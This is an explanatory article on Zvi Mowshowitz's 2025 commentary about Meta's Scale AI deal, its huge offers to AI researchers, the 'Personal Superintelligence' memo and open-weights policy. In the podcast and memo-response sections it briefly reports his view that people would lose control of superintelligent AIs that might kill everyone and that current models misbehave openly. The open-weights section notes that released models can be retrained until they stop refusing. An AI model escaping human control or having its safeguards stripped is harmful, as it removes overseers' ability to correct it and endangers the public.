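# Zvi Mowshowitz on Meta's hiring of AI researchers, June to August 2025

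## Mowshowitz's newsletter and Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI models. It also hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory devoted to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in essentially every intellectual task. Over the same weeks Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered researchers at rival companies pay that reached nine figures, according to some reports. At the end of the month he put all of Meta's AI work under Wang in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, commented on these events week by week and viewed them unfavorably from the start.

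Mowshowitz follows AI closely because he expects it to go badly. In the spring of 2025 he appeared on Nathan Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, in an episode titled *Is o3 AGI?* Labenz told listeners that Mowshowitz's "p(doom)", the probability he gives to AI ending in catastrophe for humanity, had risen to 70%. Mowshowitz argued that if superintelligent systems spread to everyone, they will compete with one another and people will stop mattering, while if a few people control them, everyone else faces a coup or a permanent ruler. He knew of no good plan for avoiding both. He took some comfort that current models misbehave openly, where researchers can catch them, and that further progress might turn out to be hard. He said he would rather see companies automate ordinary work than raise the raw intelligence of their models. He therefore had little reason to want another company at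 the front of the race, which may have influenced his judgment that Meta will not get there.

Most of what Mowshowitz wrote about Meta that summer appeared in his weekly roundup, a numbered Thursday post that covers the week's AI news item by item. *AI #120*, the post of 12 June 2025, has about three dozen headings, on subjects including voice cloning, school tutoring and chip exports. Under each heading he quotes a news paragraph or a social media post, with its author's name in front, then adds anything from a single sarcastic line to several paragraphs of argument. Sometimes he adds nothing. A quotation in a roundup is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks, and his comments are judgements made within days of the event. He does stand by his comments, though. On the podcast he called his posts "canon", because he writes them after he has had time to think, and described his conversation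 as off the cuff.

### Meta in the spring of 2025

Meta had done well out of AI in 2023 and 2024. Its Llama models had open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and modify the trained parameters. Their popularity helped the company recover from its disappointing turn to the metaverse, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*. But Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a flop. Critics complained of a rushed release, a lack of transparency and possibly inflated test scores, and there were signs that Meta was falling behind even other makers of open models, such as China's DeepSeek.

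People were also leaving Meta. Joelle Pineau, who had led its long-standing research laboratory, FAIR, stepped down in April. Three researchers had left the year before to found a startup, Yutori. Boris Cherny, a software engineer, had left for Anthropic, where he created its coding tool, Claude Code. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* repeats a remark that unnamed employees made to Fortune, that FAIR was "dying a slow death". Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and Meta's chief scientist, instead called it a "new beginning". LeCun had also said publicly that he doubted large language models would ever reach human-level intelligence, though Meta was about to announce a superintelligence laboratory.

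Labenz raised all this with Mowshowitz on the podcast, calling Llama 4 one of the biggest duds in recent launch history and asking whether Meta was still a "live player", a competitor capable of original moves. Labenz thought it was, given Meta's computing power and Zuckerberg's record of catching up after falling behind. Mowshowitz disagreed, saying that Meta was "deeply dysfunctional in this area" and that he no longer counted it among the top laboratories. He allowed that a company with so much money and hardware is never entirely out of contention, and that Meta might revive if it made large changes, but he saw no sign of it clearing out its staff or fixing whatever was wrong with its recruiting. He also doubted that Meta needed a leading model, and the whole effort looked to him like a vanity project. In his view, Meta could run its social networks on models six months or a year behind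 the best, or adapt somebody else's open model.

Later in the conversation he said Meta was struggling because it was "a horrible place to work", LeCun was more or less in charge and did not believe in human-level AI, and the company was "obviously evil". He said all of this made it hard to recruit anyone good. Labenz declined to endorse every item on this list, and the point about LeCun is imprecise. According to Goldman, Zuckerberg spent his billions on generative AI outside FAIR, so LeCun's scepticism probably explains less about Llama 4 than Mowshowitz implied. Mowshowitz's main point, though, was that Meta had plenty of money and chips but too few people who knew what to do with them, and Zuckerberg seems to have reached much the same conclusion. In the spring Mowshowitz had said that large changes and better recruiting could bring Meta back, and in June Meta tried both.

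### The deal

Wang co-founded Scale in 2016, when he was a teenager, and built up a large workforce of contractors who labelled text and images for training AI models. As the models improved, simple labels became less useful, and Scale began to hire better-paid contractors with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were customers. Verdict gives Scale's 2024 revenue as $870 million, of which Google paid $150 million. Wang became the world's youngest self-made billionaire at 24 and joined Meta at 28.

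Meta paid $14.3 billion for its 49% stake, valuing the company at a little over $29 billion, about twice its value a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives $14.8 billion, a figure from before either company had confirmed anything. Meta's shares carry no votes. Some of the money went to Scale's existing shareholders and employees. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reports that Meta expected to take only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees along with Wang. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, became interim chief executive.

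The arrangement had precedents. Microsoft had recently hired the leadership of Inflection AI without buying the company, and Amazon had done the same with Adept and Google with Character.AI. People in the industry call this an acquihire, meaning the purchase of a company, or of a stake in it, mainly to obtain its people. Under such an arrangement the smaller company continues to exist, at least formally, and competition regulators find it harder to intervene because there is no ordinary merger to block.

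After the purchase, Scale's customers also had to consider how much Meta might learn about their next models, because a laboratory's orders for training data give the supplier a fair idea of what it is trying to teach a model. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. Within days of the deal, it was talking to Scale's competitors and planning to leave, according to a Reuters story published by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025).

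OpenAI's departure is harder to attribute to Meta. OpenAI confirmed the following week that it was phasing Scale out, but its spokesperson told Metz that the process had started well before the deal, because Scale lacked the expertise that OpenAI's newer models required. This is somewhat at odds with what OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said right after the announcement, that the company meant to keep working with Scale. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

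### What Mowshowitz wrote on 12 June

*AI #120* came out on the day Meta and Scale announced the deal, but Mowshowitz evidently wrote the passage beforehand, since he describes Meta as "attempting" to buy its share. The passage is under the heading "Meta Also Shows Us the Money" and follows a discussion of the offers to researchers. He links the two with a joke, asking how about eleven figures if a nine-figure signing bonus seems extravagant. The joke treats the purchase of half a company as a payment for one man.

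Mowshowitz's own analysis of the deal is one sentence, in which he explains that he says "attempted" because "staying at 49% does not get you out of merger scrutiny". He relies on other people for the rest of the analysis.

Mowshowitz quotes most from Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery. Thompson thought the simplest explanation was "a very expensive acquihire" of Wang, with the price partly offset because Meta would have paid Scale for data anyway. Thompson observed that Wang is not a researcher but is an executive who knows the field, and that Meta needed leadership as well as talent. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer read the deal the same way.

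This reading holds up fairly well. Meta did get other things, including priority access to Scale's data operation and a claim on nearly half the value of a business with substantial revenue. But much of that value depended on customers who had an obvious reason to leave once Meta bought in. A buyer that mainly wanted the business would probably not have removed its founder and alarmed its largest client in the same week. Whether Wang was the right person to hire is a separate question. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* credits him with expertise in training and evaluating models, while Ina Fried of Axios thought Scale "an unusual target" for a superintelligence effort because it was known for the more manual parts of AI.

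Mowshowitz then turns to Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who had already noticed several laboratories backing away from Scale. Patel pointed out that Meta had fallen behind despite heavy spending on computing, staff and data. He asked whether the deal was desperation or leadership, and what Meta should have done instead. Mowshowitz quotes the questions without replying, but he had in effect answered the first by opening the section with the claim that Meta was "desperate enough to recruit AI talent" to go big on its new laboratory. The second is harder for a critic to answer. Mowshowitz comes closest in the podcast, where he suggested that Meta did not need to be at the frontier. That position is coherent, but it was of little use to a chief executive who had already decided that Meta did.

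The last person he quotes on the deal, Alexander Doria, wondered whether Meta was trying to become the market leader in AI data by selling its users' content, preferences and actions. Google was already leaving Scale, so Meta would have had trouble finding buyers among its rivals.

### Regulators and customers afterwards

Mowshowitz was right about the law. Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025) had made the same point a day earlier, that the Clayton Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice investigate deals that stop short of control, though they have rarely done so. Meta did avoid a compulsory review because it bought a 49% stake without votes rather than control, as a Reuters report in Daily Sabah (2025) explains, and so it could finish the deal within days of the first news reports. David Olson, who teaches antitrust law at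 Boston College, called the structure smart in Stanford CIS's *Meta's $14.8 billion Scale AI deal latest test of AI partnerships*. He thought it gave Meta "a lot of protection", but accepted that the FTC might still want to examine the deal.

In August 2025 eleven public interest groups, led by NextGen Competition and Public Citizen, called for a full FTC investigation of the deal (*FTC Should Investigate Meta's Acquisition of Scale AI*). Their letter (Public Knowledge, *FTC Letter on Meta Scale transaction*, 2025) describes the deal as in effect a vertical merger, in which a company takes over its own supplier, and accuses Meta of deliberately choosing a 49% stake to avoid the regulator's scrutiny. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine acquihires to make sure companies weren't using them to get around merger review. The LexisNexis report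 on his remarks lists Meta and Scale among the recent cases.

A month later three senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any such deals that broke the law. They cited a federal regulation under which regulators must disregard a transaction's structure and judge its substance if a company chose that structure to avoid its obligations under antitrust law. Under this rule, stopping at 49% protects a buyer even less than Mowshowitz suggested, but it worked well enough in practice. The scrutiny he expected came seven months late and was directed at acquihires in general, and Meta kept what it had bought. In December 2026 Wang was both Meta's chief AI officer and Scale's chairman, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

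In July 2025 Scale dismissed 200 employees, about 14% of its workforce, and stopped working with 500 contractors. In a memo to staff, which OODA Loop summarises, Droege blamed excessive bureaucracy and "shifts in market demand". By the end of the year Scale had cut pay, and one investor was comparing the company to a "gutted fish", a phrase the senators quoted in their letter.

In September 2025, Droege said in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) that he had begun to move Scale from labelling towards building AI applications, with government as a main customer. His permanent successor, Francis deSouza, joined from Google Cloud in August 2026 and had experience selling to large companies. Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that the applications business was on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. Scale AI (2026) named BP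 and the Mayo Clinic as new customers.

In early December 2026 Scale dismissed dozens more people, from the team that refines models for leading laboratories. Faisal (2026), in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*, lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers. If that is correct, they either came back or never entirely left, and the exodus of June 2025 was less complete than it looked. Faisal also reports that Scale was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, more than it earned before Meta invested. Its last confirmed valuation is still the $29 billion set by Meta's purchase.

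## What Meta offered, who accepted, and what Mowshowitz made of it

Mowshowitz covered Meta's pay in two places in *AI #120*, and the sums in the second are much larger. Under the heading "We Took Our Talents", he writes that "Anthropic is winning the AI talent wars and Meta is losing hard", and quotes a post by the investor Deedy Das. Das had heard that week of about three people whom Meta lost to OpenAI or Anthropic despite offering more than $2 million a year. He added that Anthropic still had about 80% of its staff two years in, the highest in the industry. Under "Meta Also Shows Us the Money", Das describes more recent offers, saying that Zuckerberg was personally negotiating packages of more than $10 million a year, in cash, with people at the big laboratories. An anonymous account adds that Meta had offered one researcher $75 million, and that offers to dozens of others could reach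 nine figures.

This is weak evidence that Meta was losing, because it rests on only three cases and Das works for Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* repeats his post and adds counts of people changing employers. For each person who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, 10.6 moved the other way, and the ratio with OpenAI was 8.2 to one. Anthropic was clearly attractive, but these counts don't cover Meta. Anthropic's staff also had a financial reason to stay, because their shares were gaining value quickly. Mowshowitz gave much of the credit to Anthropic's culture and its attempt to develop AI safely, though he admitted that the people he meets are "a highly biased sample".

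### Why a high bid looked like a bad sign

Mowshowitz starts his argument about the larger offers from a comment by a poster called vsouders, who asked why Meta would spend so much on people who hadn't made a great leap in their existing jobs. The objection is weak because several of the people Meta later hired had helped OpenAI build its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were probably the field's biggest advance of the previous year.

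Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion with a better argument. He calls it "a very clear negative indicator when you have to bid this high". He does not explain why, but presumably his reasoning is that researchers compare whole jobs, including the colleagues, the computing power and the chance of doing important work. If a researcher would join OpenAI for $5 million a year but Meta only for $50 million, the $45 million difference measures how much worse the job at Meta looks to someone well placed to judge it. On this view, the high bid is evidence of a problem Meta already had, and does no harm in itself.

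He allows that the money might work, since "everyone has a price". But he thinks money alone is a poor way to get the best people, or to make them care once they have arrived. If money is the only attraction, the people who accept will tend to be those who care most about money, and they may not be the most able. Someone who joined for the money and already has it also may not try very hard. Goldman (2025), writing on the same day, quoted someone with a similar view, who said that "aura is not for sale" and that prestige compounds and draws the top people to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

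Mowshowitz also argued that anyone who did not yet work at a big laboratory, and so had no offer of $10 million or more, "would be insane to choose Meta over a rival lab". He advised them to join the rival and decide later whether to take a huge offer from Meta. The advice is sound so long as Meta pays far more for people from its rivals than for people it trains itself. If enough young researchers followed it, Meta's spending would help OpenAI and Anthropic to recruit.

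In the table of contents he sums up the passage as "Mark Zuckerberg tries using a lot More Dakka." The phrase comes from the game Warhammer 40,000, in which "dakka" is the orks' word for gunfire. Mowshowitz used it as the title of a 2017 essay, in which he argues that people often find something that works a little and then fail to try much more of it. He usually means "More Dakka" as advice, but here it is at least half a joke, because in the rest of the passage he doubts that money was what Meta lacked.

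### What the offers contained

The best-known figure for Meta's offers came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 17 June 2025. Calcalist quotes him as saying on Uncapped, his brother's podcast, that Meta had made "giant offers to a lot of people on our team", with signing bonuses of $100 million and even more than that in yearly pay. The Ringer (2025) quotes him as adding that "none of our best people" had accepted.

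People at Meta disputed this. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told staff that only a few candidates for senior posts had received offers close to that size, and that the sums combined several kinds of pay and were not just signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, wrote that none of them had received a $100 million signing bonus and called the story "fake news".

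All three men may have been telling more or less the truth, because they were talking about different things. A signing bonus is money for joining. Yearly pay includes salary, bonuses and any shares the employee gains full ownership of that year. A package's total value covers several years, and much of it is usually in shares that vest, meaning the employee receives them in stages and forfeits the rest by leaving early. At the start of July, WIRED reported that Meta had offered some OpenAI researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million of it in the first year. That averages $75 million a year, so one offer could produce headlines about $75 million, $100 million or $300 million. Meta replied that such reports misrepresented both the size and the structure of its packages.

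Even the accurate totals overstate what a recruit gained by moving. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, the offers included compensation for shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their employer. This part could be very large for a senior person at OpenAI, whose valuation had multiplied, but it only replaced what that person would lose. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* adds that Meta might tie the payouts to its own share price.

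It is also unclear how many people accepted the largest offers. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, found the refusals more incredible than the sums. He wrote that the researchers who had moved from OpenAI reportedly got smaller packages, and that nobody had yet accepted $300 million. He called this "a really bad look for Meta" and suggested that it might be why Meta had to bid so high, which is close to Mowshowitz's argument. About a week later, Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who ran the team behind Apple's own AI models, was joining Meta for more than $200 million over several years. So at least one person seems to have accepted a nine-figure package, although it was not a signing bonus and Pang would have to stay to collect all of it.

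Mowshowitz took Altman's number at face value, writing a week after *AI #120* that Altman "confirms" the $100 million signing bonuses. He should have been more skeptical, because Altman was describing a competitor's private offers and had an interest in making anyone who left look greedy. But Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend heavily on the exact figure. Even if Meta had to pay only $50 million to someone who would have worked for OpenAI for much less, the gap would still need explaining.

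### The founding of Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff on 30 June. Wang became chief AI officer, and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, joined him to run products and applied research. In *6 July 2025*, the analyst Benedict Evans (2025) described Zuckerberg as trying to "hire and buy his way back" to leadership in language models, and counted about a dozen senior researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta had also hired Daniel Gross, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

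The memo named eleven new researchers and engineers, seven of them from OpenAI. Shengjia Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, and became the new laboratory's chief scientist in July. Trapit Bansal had worked on the training method behind OpenAI's reasoning models, and Hongyu Ren and Jiahui Yu had contributed to several of the later ones. Huiwen Chang had worked on image generation in GPT-4o. Jack Rae and Pei Sun came from Google DeepMind, where Rae had led the initial training of the Gemini models and Sun had worked on Gemini's reasoning and coding. Joel Pobar came from Anthropic, where he had worked on running models efficiently, and had earlier spent eleven years at Meta. Beyer and his two Zurich colleagues, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, were not on the list. At Google they had helped invent the vision transformer, now a standard design for AI systems that process images.

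This is a strong group, which counts against the simplest version of Mowshowitz's claim about selection, that Meta would get only people nobody else wanted. Altman told his staff that Meta had failed to get OpenAI's top people and had gone quite far down its own list, but outsiders could not check that list. The hires were also well suited to Meta's needs, since Llama 4 had disappointed and Meta had no leading reasoning model. But they came from several companies, most had not worked together, and their new head was not a researcher.

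### OpenAI's response

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told employees in a memo that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, he also told them that executives were "recalibrating" pay and looking for other ways to reward the people they most valued. OpenAI's stock-based compensation had already grown more than fivefold in 2024 to $4.4 billion, more than its revenue for the year. In the months after the memo, OpenAI paid retention bonuses, let shares vest faster, and hired engineers from Meta, Tesla and xAI.

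In December, according to Fortune (2025), Chen said on a podcast that Meta had gone after half of his direct reports, that it had a $10 billion budget for talent, and that Zuckerberg had personally cooked soup for researchers and delivered it to them. The budget is a rival's estimate. If the soup story is right, it slightly complicates Mowshowitz's description of Meta as trying to pay "purely in money". Zuckerberg was also spending a lot of his own time on recruiting, and he could promise each researcher an unusual amount of computing power.

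### How Mowshowitz's view developed

In the June comment where he accepted the $100 million figure, Mowshowitz called Altman "spot on" about the effect on Meta's culture. He expected adverse selection, in which an offer draws the people the employer least wants, and thought the incentives inside the laboratory would be "all wrong". He also had little doubt, though he had not said so the week before, that the campaign was "working" in the narrow sense of raising OpenAI's expenses. Chen's memo later that month supported this. Mowshowitz did not pursue the point, but raising a rival's costs may have been worth something to Zuckerberg even when the researcher said no, since Meta could fund a bidding war from advertising while OpenAI was losing money.

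On 17 July, in *AI #125*, Mowshowitz discussed why Meta had failed with Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models. Dylan Patel's SemiAnalysis blamed particular technical errors, but Mowshowitz preferred to blame "a general failure of execution". If SemiAnalysis was right, a few excellent researchers could correct the errors, and $300 million might be cheap. They can do much less about an organisation that carries out its plans badly, particularly if they are new to it.

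The same post also discusses pay at other companies. Boris Cherny, who had left Meta for Anthropic, and his colleague Cat Wu had gone to Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and returned to Anthropic two weeks later, "presumably with large raises", Mowshowitz wrote. If so, Anthropic was also paying to keep people, not relying on its culture alone. The leaders of Windsurf, a coding startup, had just left for Google in a deal that gave nothing to employees whose shares had not begun to vest. Cognition then bought what remained of the company and let everyone's shares vest immediately. Mowshowitz repeats a warning that startup employees would learn to treat their shares as worthless if such deals became normal, but he was not much troubled, because Cognition had fully compensated the staff. Still, the episode gave researchers weighing Meta's offer a reason to prefer cash or publicly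 traded shares.

By 7 August the reported offers had reached a billion dollars. The best-known offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, who refused. Some people took such refusals as a sign that researchers expected enormous progress soon, and so expected to do even better elsewhere. Mowshowitz agreed that the refusals were evidence for this, "but far from conclusive". He pointed out that Tulloch had spent eleven years at Meta and knew what going back would be like. Pobar, who had spent just as long there, did go back, and Tulloch went back in October.

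This complicates the June argument. If researchers turned Meta down because they expected their startup shares to be worth a fortune, their refusals are weaker evidence about Meta. Expecting rapid progress can also be a reason to take the money. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers worry that AI will soon automate their own work and want to sell their expertise while it commands a premium.

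Mowshowitz's views shifted most clearly that summer on whether the price made sense for Meta. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that Meta could easily justify pay packages of a billion dollars, because it was worth about $2 trillion and that value rested on the quality of its AI. Mowshowitz objected only to the claim that Meta's value rested on its AI. He thought the company's value had grown roughly tenfold in a few years because its social networks were so profitable, and that investors who wanted to bet on AI would do better to buy Google. He did not dispute that a truly top researcher could be a bargain at a billion dollars. In June he had written about high bids only as a bad sign, but by August he seems to have accepted that they could also be good business.

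### Whether the pay was rational

Andrew Ng, who has led large AI teams at Google and Baidu, explains the economics of Meta's high pay by comparing the company with Netflix. Netflix expected to spend $18 billion on content in 2025. The pay of its 14,000 employees is small by comparison, so it can routinely pay above the market rate. Foxconn, which employs more than a million people to make electronics, has to watch wages much more closely. On this view, an AI laboratory is like Netflix, except that its large expense is chips rather than content.

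Meta's own numbers fit the comparison. Ten packages of $300 million over four years would cost $3 billion, or $750 million a year. Evans (2025), in *3 August 2025*, gives Meta's planned capital spending for 2025 as $66 billion to $72 billion, up from $39 billion in 2024. The ten researchers would therefore cost 1.0% to 1.1% of its 2025 capital spending. The increase over 2024, at least $27 billion, would pay them for 36 years. Even Chen's figure of $10 billion, spread over four years, would be less than 4% of 2025 capital spending each year.

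If ten people could make all that equipment just over 1% more useful, they would roughly pay for themselves. The required improvement is actually higher, because much of the equipment serves Meta's advertising and social networks, where a researcher training new models may change little. But even if only a quarter of the spending depended on their work, improving the results of that quarter by less than 5% would be enough. One good decision about how to train a large model could do that, and the failure of Behemoth had shown Meta how much damage bad decisions could do. Meta was also planning far larger data centres, including Hyperion, which would eventually draw five gigawatts, so the required percentage would probably fall.

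None of this refutes Mowshowitz, because a bid can be both rational and a bad sign. OpenAI and Google were also buying enormous amounts of computing power, so by Ng's argument they had the same reason to pay their researchers well. That explains why pay rose across the industry, but not why Meta had to offer so much more than the others, which was Mowshowitz's subject. Any employer arriving late would have had to pay some of that premium, since people who move give up unvested shares and familiar colleagues. The rest probably reflects what researchers thought of Meta after Llama 4. Bidding high made sense for a company with a great deal of money, plenty of chips and a poor reputation.

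A highly paid hire can also attract other researchers. An interviewee in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) compared a famous researcher to a star quarterback, whose arrival persuades other good players to join. If that is right, it is worth overpaying the first recruits, and later ones should accept less. The same interviewee warned that a "trophy case of researchers" is not a team, and that existing staff who feel undervalued may leave.

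The historical evidence for Mowshowitz's view is weaker than his reasoning. A commentary in Fortune (2025) lists expensive hires that failed, including Henrique de Castro, whom Yahoo hired from Google for about $60 million and who lasted little more than a year. But de Castro worked in advertising sales, not research, and a list of failures doesn't show how often expensive hires fail.

The claim about selection has held up better, though it applies to more companies than Meta. Axios reports that by August 2026 several of Meta's prized recruits had left, some for OpenAI. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had grown concerned that new people were joining Anthropic for the money and not the mission. Anthropic's shares had become so valuable that they created a version of the problem Mowshowitz had seen in Meta's cash offers.

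## The "Personal Superintelligence" memo and Meta's policy on open weights

On 30 July 2025, a month after he announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg published a memo about what he wanted the lab to build. He makes four claims in it, the last about the policy of open release that had made Llama popular. However, Karpf (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas*, counted 616 words and thought Zuckerberg had said "almost nothing at all" in them.

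### What Zuckerberg claimed

Zuckerberg opens Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* memo by writing that the company had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and he calls the improvement slow but undeniable. He names no system and gives no measurement, so the memo offers no evidence that a system at Meta was making itself better without much human help. If he means only that Meta's engineers were using AI to help build AI, hardly anyone would disagree. Mowshowitz had written two weeks earlier, in *AI #125*, that AI was already speeding up work on AI to a meaningful degree.

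Zuckerberg's second claim, that superintelligence is "now in sight", depends on something like the stronger meaning, because slow improvement might level off or continue for decades. He gives no date, writing only that the rest of the decade will probably be decisive. Meta's recent results did little to support the claim, since its Behemoth model had just failed.

Zuckerberg's third claim is that everyone should have a "personal superintelligence", very capable AI that each person directs towards their own goals. He contrasts this with unnamed others in the industry who, he writes, would use superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work and leave humanity living on "a dole of its output". His version would help people create things, have adventures and be better friends. It would know its users well, partly through glasses that see and hear what they do. In support, he writes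 that two hundred years ago 90% of people were farmers, and that technology freed most of them to do other things. But this example weakens his argument, because technology freed those people by automating farm work.

Zuckerberg writes that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta will have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He does not explain which models Meta might hold back or who would decide.

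In 2024, Zuckerberg had argued that open release made AI safer. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his reasoning that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions can keep bad actors in check because they have more computing power. He also thought Meta lost little by publishing a model, since competitors would soon have one nearly as good.

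The memo does not explain why superintelligence would change either argument. The safety argument depends on who has more computing power, and more capable models do not obviously alter that. The commercial argument is different, because a company that expects to be ahead has more to lose by publishing, and Meta had just committed billions of dollars to getting ahead. The press had already reported in mid-July that the new laboratory was considering a closed model. Safety was therefore probably not the only reason for the new caution. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took the memo as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases, although Zuckerberg still said the company would publish some of its work.

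Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quoted on the memo, joked that "personal superintelligence for everyone" sounds like a promise of open weights until someone asks whether it is one. The distinction matters because if everyone's personal AI runs on Meta's computers, Meta can change it or take it away, which gives the company a good deal of central control.

### Mowshowitz's response

Mowshowitz responded the next day with two objections. One was that people would not limit a personal superintelligence to personal uses, because somebody would use theirs to automate everyone else's work. He quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought Meta could prevent this only with extremely restrictive rules, and would then lose its customers to companies without such rules. This is the stronger objection, because it doesn't depend on a particular view of the dangers of AI. A business owner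 with a superintelligent assistant will presumably ask it to do the staff's work.

His other objection was that AI this capable would not remain a tool. He expected the people who handed the most over to their AIs to overrun everyone else, and probably to lose control of the AIs in the process. Alternatively, nobody might control the AIs from the start, and they would then quite likely kill everyone. He thought preventing this would take deliberate intervention, and that nobody knew how to do it. A reader who doubts that AI will be so hard to control can reject this objection and still accept the first.

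Mowshowitz concluded that Zuckerberg was describing "Insufficiently Advanced AI", meaning AI too weak to do most useful work or to threaten anyone. He suspected that Zuckerberg could not think about anything stronger, and repeated a second-hand story that Zuckerberg tells potential recruits how good a self-improving AI would become at recommending Reels, Meta's short videos. Mowshowitz thought better feeds and glasses were enough to explain even a billion-dollar offer to a researcher, so he did not think the size of the offers showed that Zuckerberg believed in superintelligence.

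A week later Mowshowitz asked whether Zuckerberg was lying, mistaken or choosing to misunderstand. He was fairly relaxed about Meta possibly building only glasses and a better Reels algorithm, since he presumed that everyone would die if it built a real superintelligence. But he was angry about the damage to the word "superintelligence". In *Mark Zuckerberg Says 'Superintelligence' Is Imminent. What Is It?*, The Free Press had asked several people what the word meant. The chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity praised Zuckerberg's vision without defining superintelligence. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, thought Meta wanted to replace people's agency with that of machines it controls, which Mowshowitz called a great answer. Eugenia Kuyda, who runs the chatbot company Replika, hoped personal AI would relieve loneliness, and Mowshowitz objected that this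 treated superintelligence as a matter of product design.

Shakeel Hashim argued much the same in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*. He wrote that other executives use "superintelligence" in its usual sense and talk about curing cancer or colonising Mars, while Zuckerberg "offers us smart glasses". Hashim considered whether Zuckerberg was playing the technology down to reassure investors, and a Meta employee had told him that Zuckerberg was more thoughtful in private. Hashim was not persuaded, partly because of Zuckerberg's history. Years earlier, DeepMind's founders had been wary of selling to him because he did not share their concerns about AI.

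Hashim and Mowshowitz did not reach this view independently. Mowshowitz quoted Hashim's posts, both relied on Adler, and Transformer tells the Reels story in almost the same words as Mowshowitz. AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion* reached a similar conclusion before its writer had seen Mowshowitz's. Others besides Zuckerberg also used the word "superintelligence" loosely. Karpf thought it was just a new name for artificial general intelligence, which Altman and others had been promising for years. Mowshowitz had complained in *AI #125* that Altman talked about future jobs as if superintelligence would leave life mostly unchanged.

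Neil Chilson, who works on technology policy, read the memo more favourably. He compared Zuckerberg's idea to the Primer in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, an interactive book that teaches and guides the child who owns it. He thought critics who found the glasses boring had missed the point, because users would do the interesting things, not Zuckerberg. Mowshowitz answered that if people are still the ones doing the interesting things, the AI isn't superintelligent. He added that nobody could build the Primer without making many other things possible. Chilson's reading makes the memo a reasonable plan for a consumer product over the next few years, but it doesn't justify calling that product "superintelligence".

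### Why Mowshowitz objects to open weights

Mowshowitz gave Zuckerberg a little credit for the sentence on open source, since it suggested that Meta might not publish a superintelligence as soon as it had one. His objection to publishing one starts with the control a company loses when it releases a model's weights. If the company keeps the weights private, people have to use the model through its servers, so it can turn customers away, watch for misuse, add new filters when someone gets round the old ones, or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own hardware and retrain it until it stops refusing requests.

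In June 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that open release removes a developer's ability to "gate the system" and any safeguards that work "when the user cares". An open model's safeguards may stop a casual user, but not someone determined to remove them, and determined people are the most likely to do serious harm.

Released weights also cannot be recalled, as Altman explained when OpenAI postponed an open model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Mowshowitz praised the delay in *AI #125*, although he thought releasing that model would probably be fine. He does not oppose every open release. In June he had suggested that OpenAI might publish GPT-4.5, which it was about to withdraw from developers, if it considered the model too far behind to be useful. He thinks open weights change from a public service to a public hazard at some level of capability, but he did not say what that level was.

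One argument for open weights is that outsiders can examine the model properly. Mowshowitz's June comments came in a discussion of one such case, in which researchers at Cornell and Stanford had found that one of Meta's Llama models had memorised 42% of a Harry Potter book. They needed the weights to calculate how likely the model was to produce each passage. The law professor James Grimmelmann worried that such research would put open models in more legal danger than closed ones. Mowshowitz agreed that this would be unfair if the closed models had memorised the book as well. He thought a court could simply make OpenAI allow the same tests. But a court can do that only once somebody has sued, and most of what researchers want to know about a model will never be the subject of a lawsuit.

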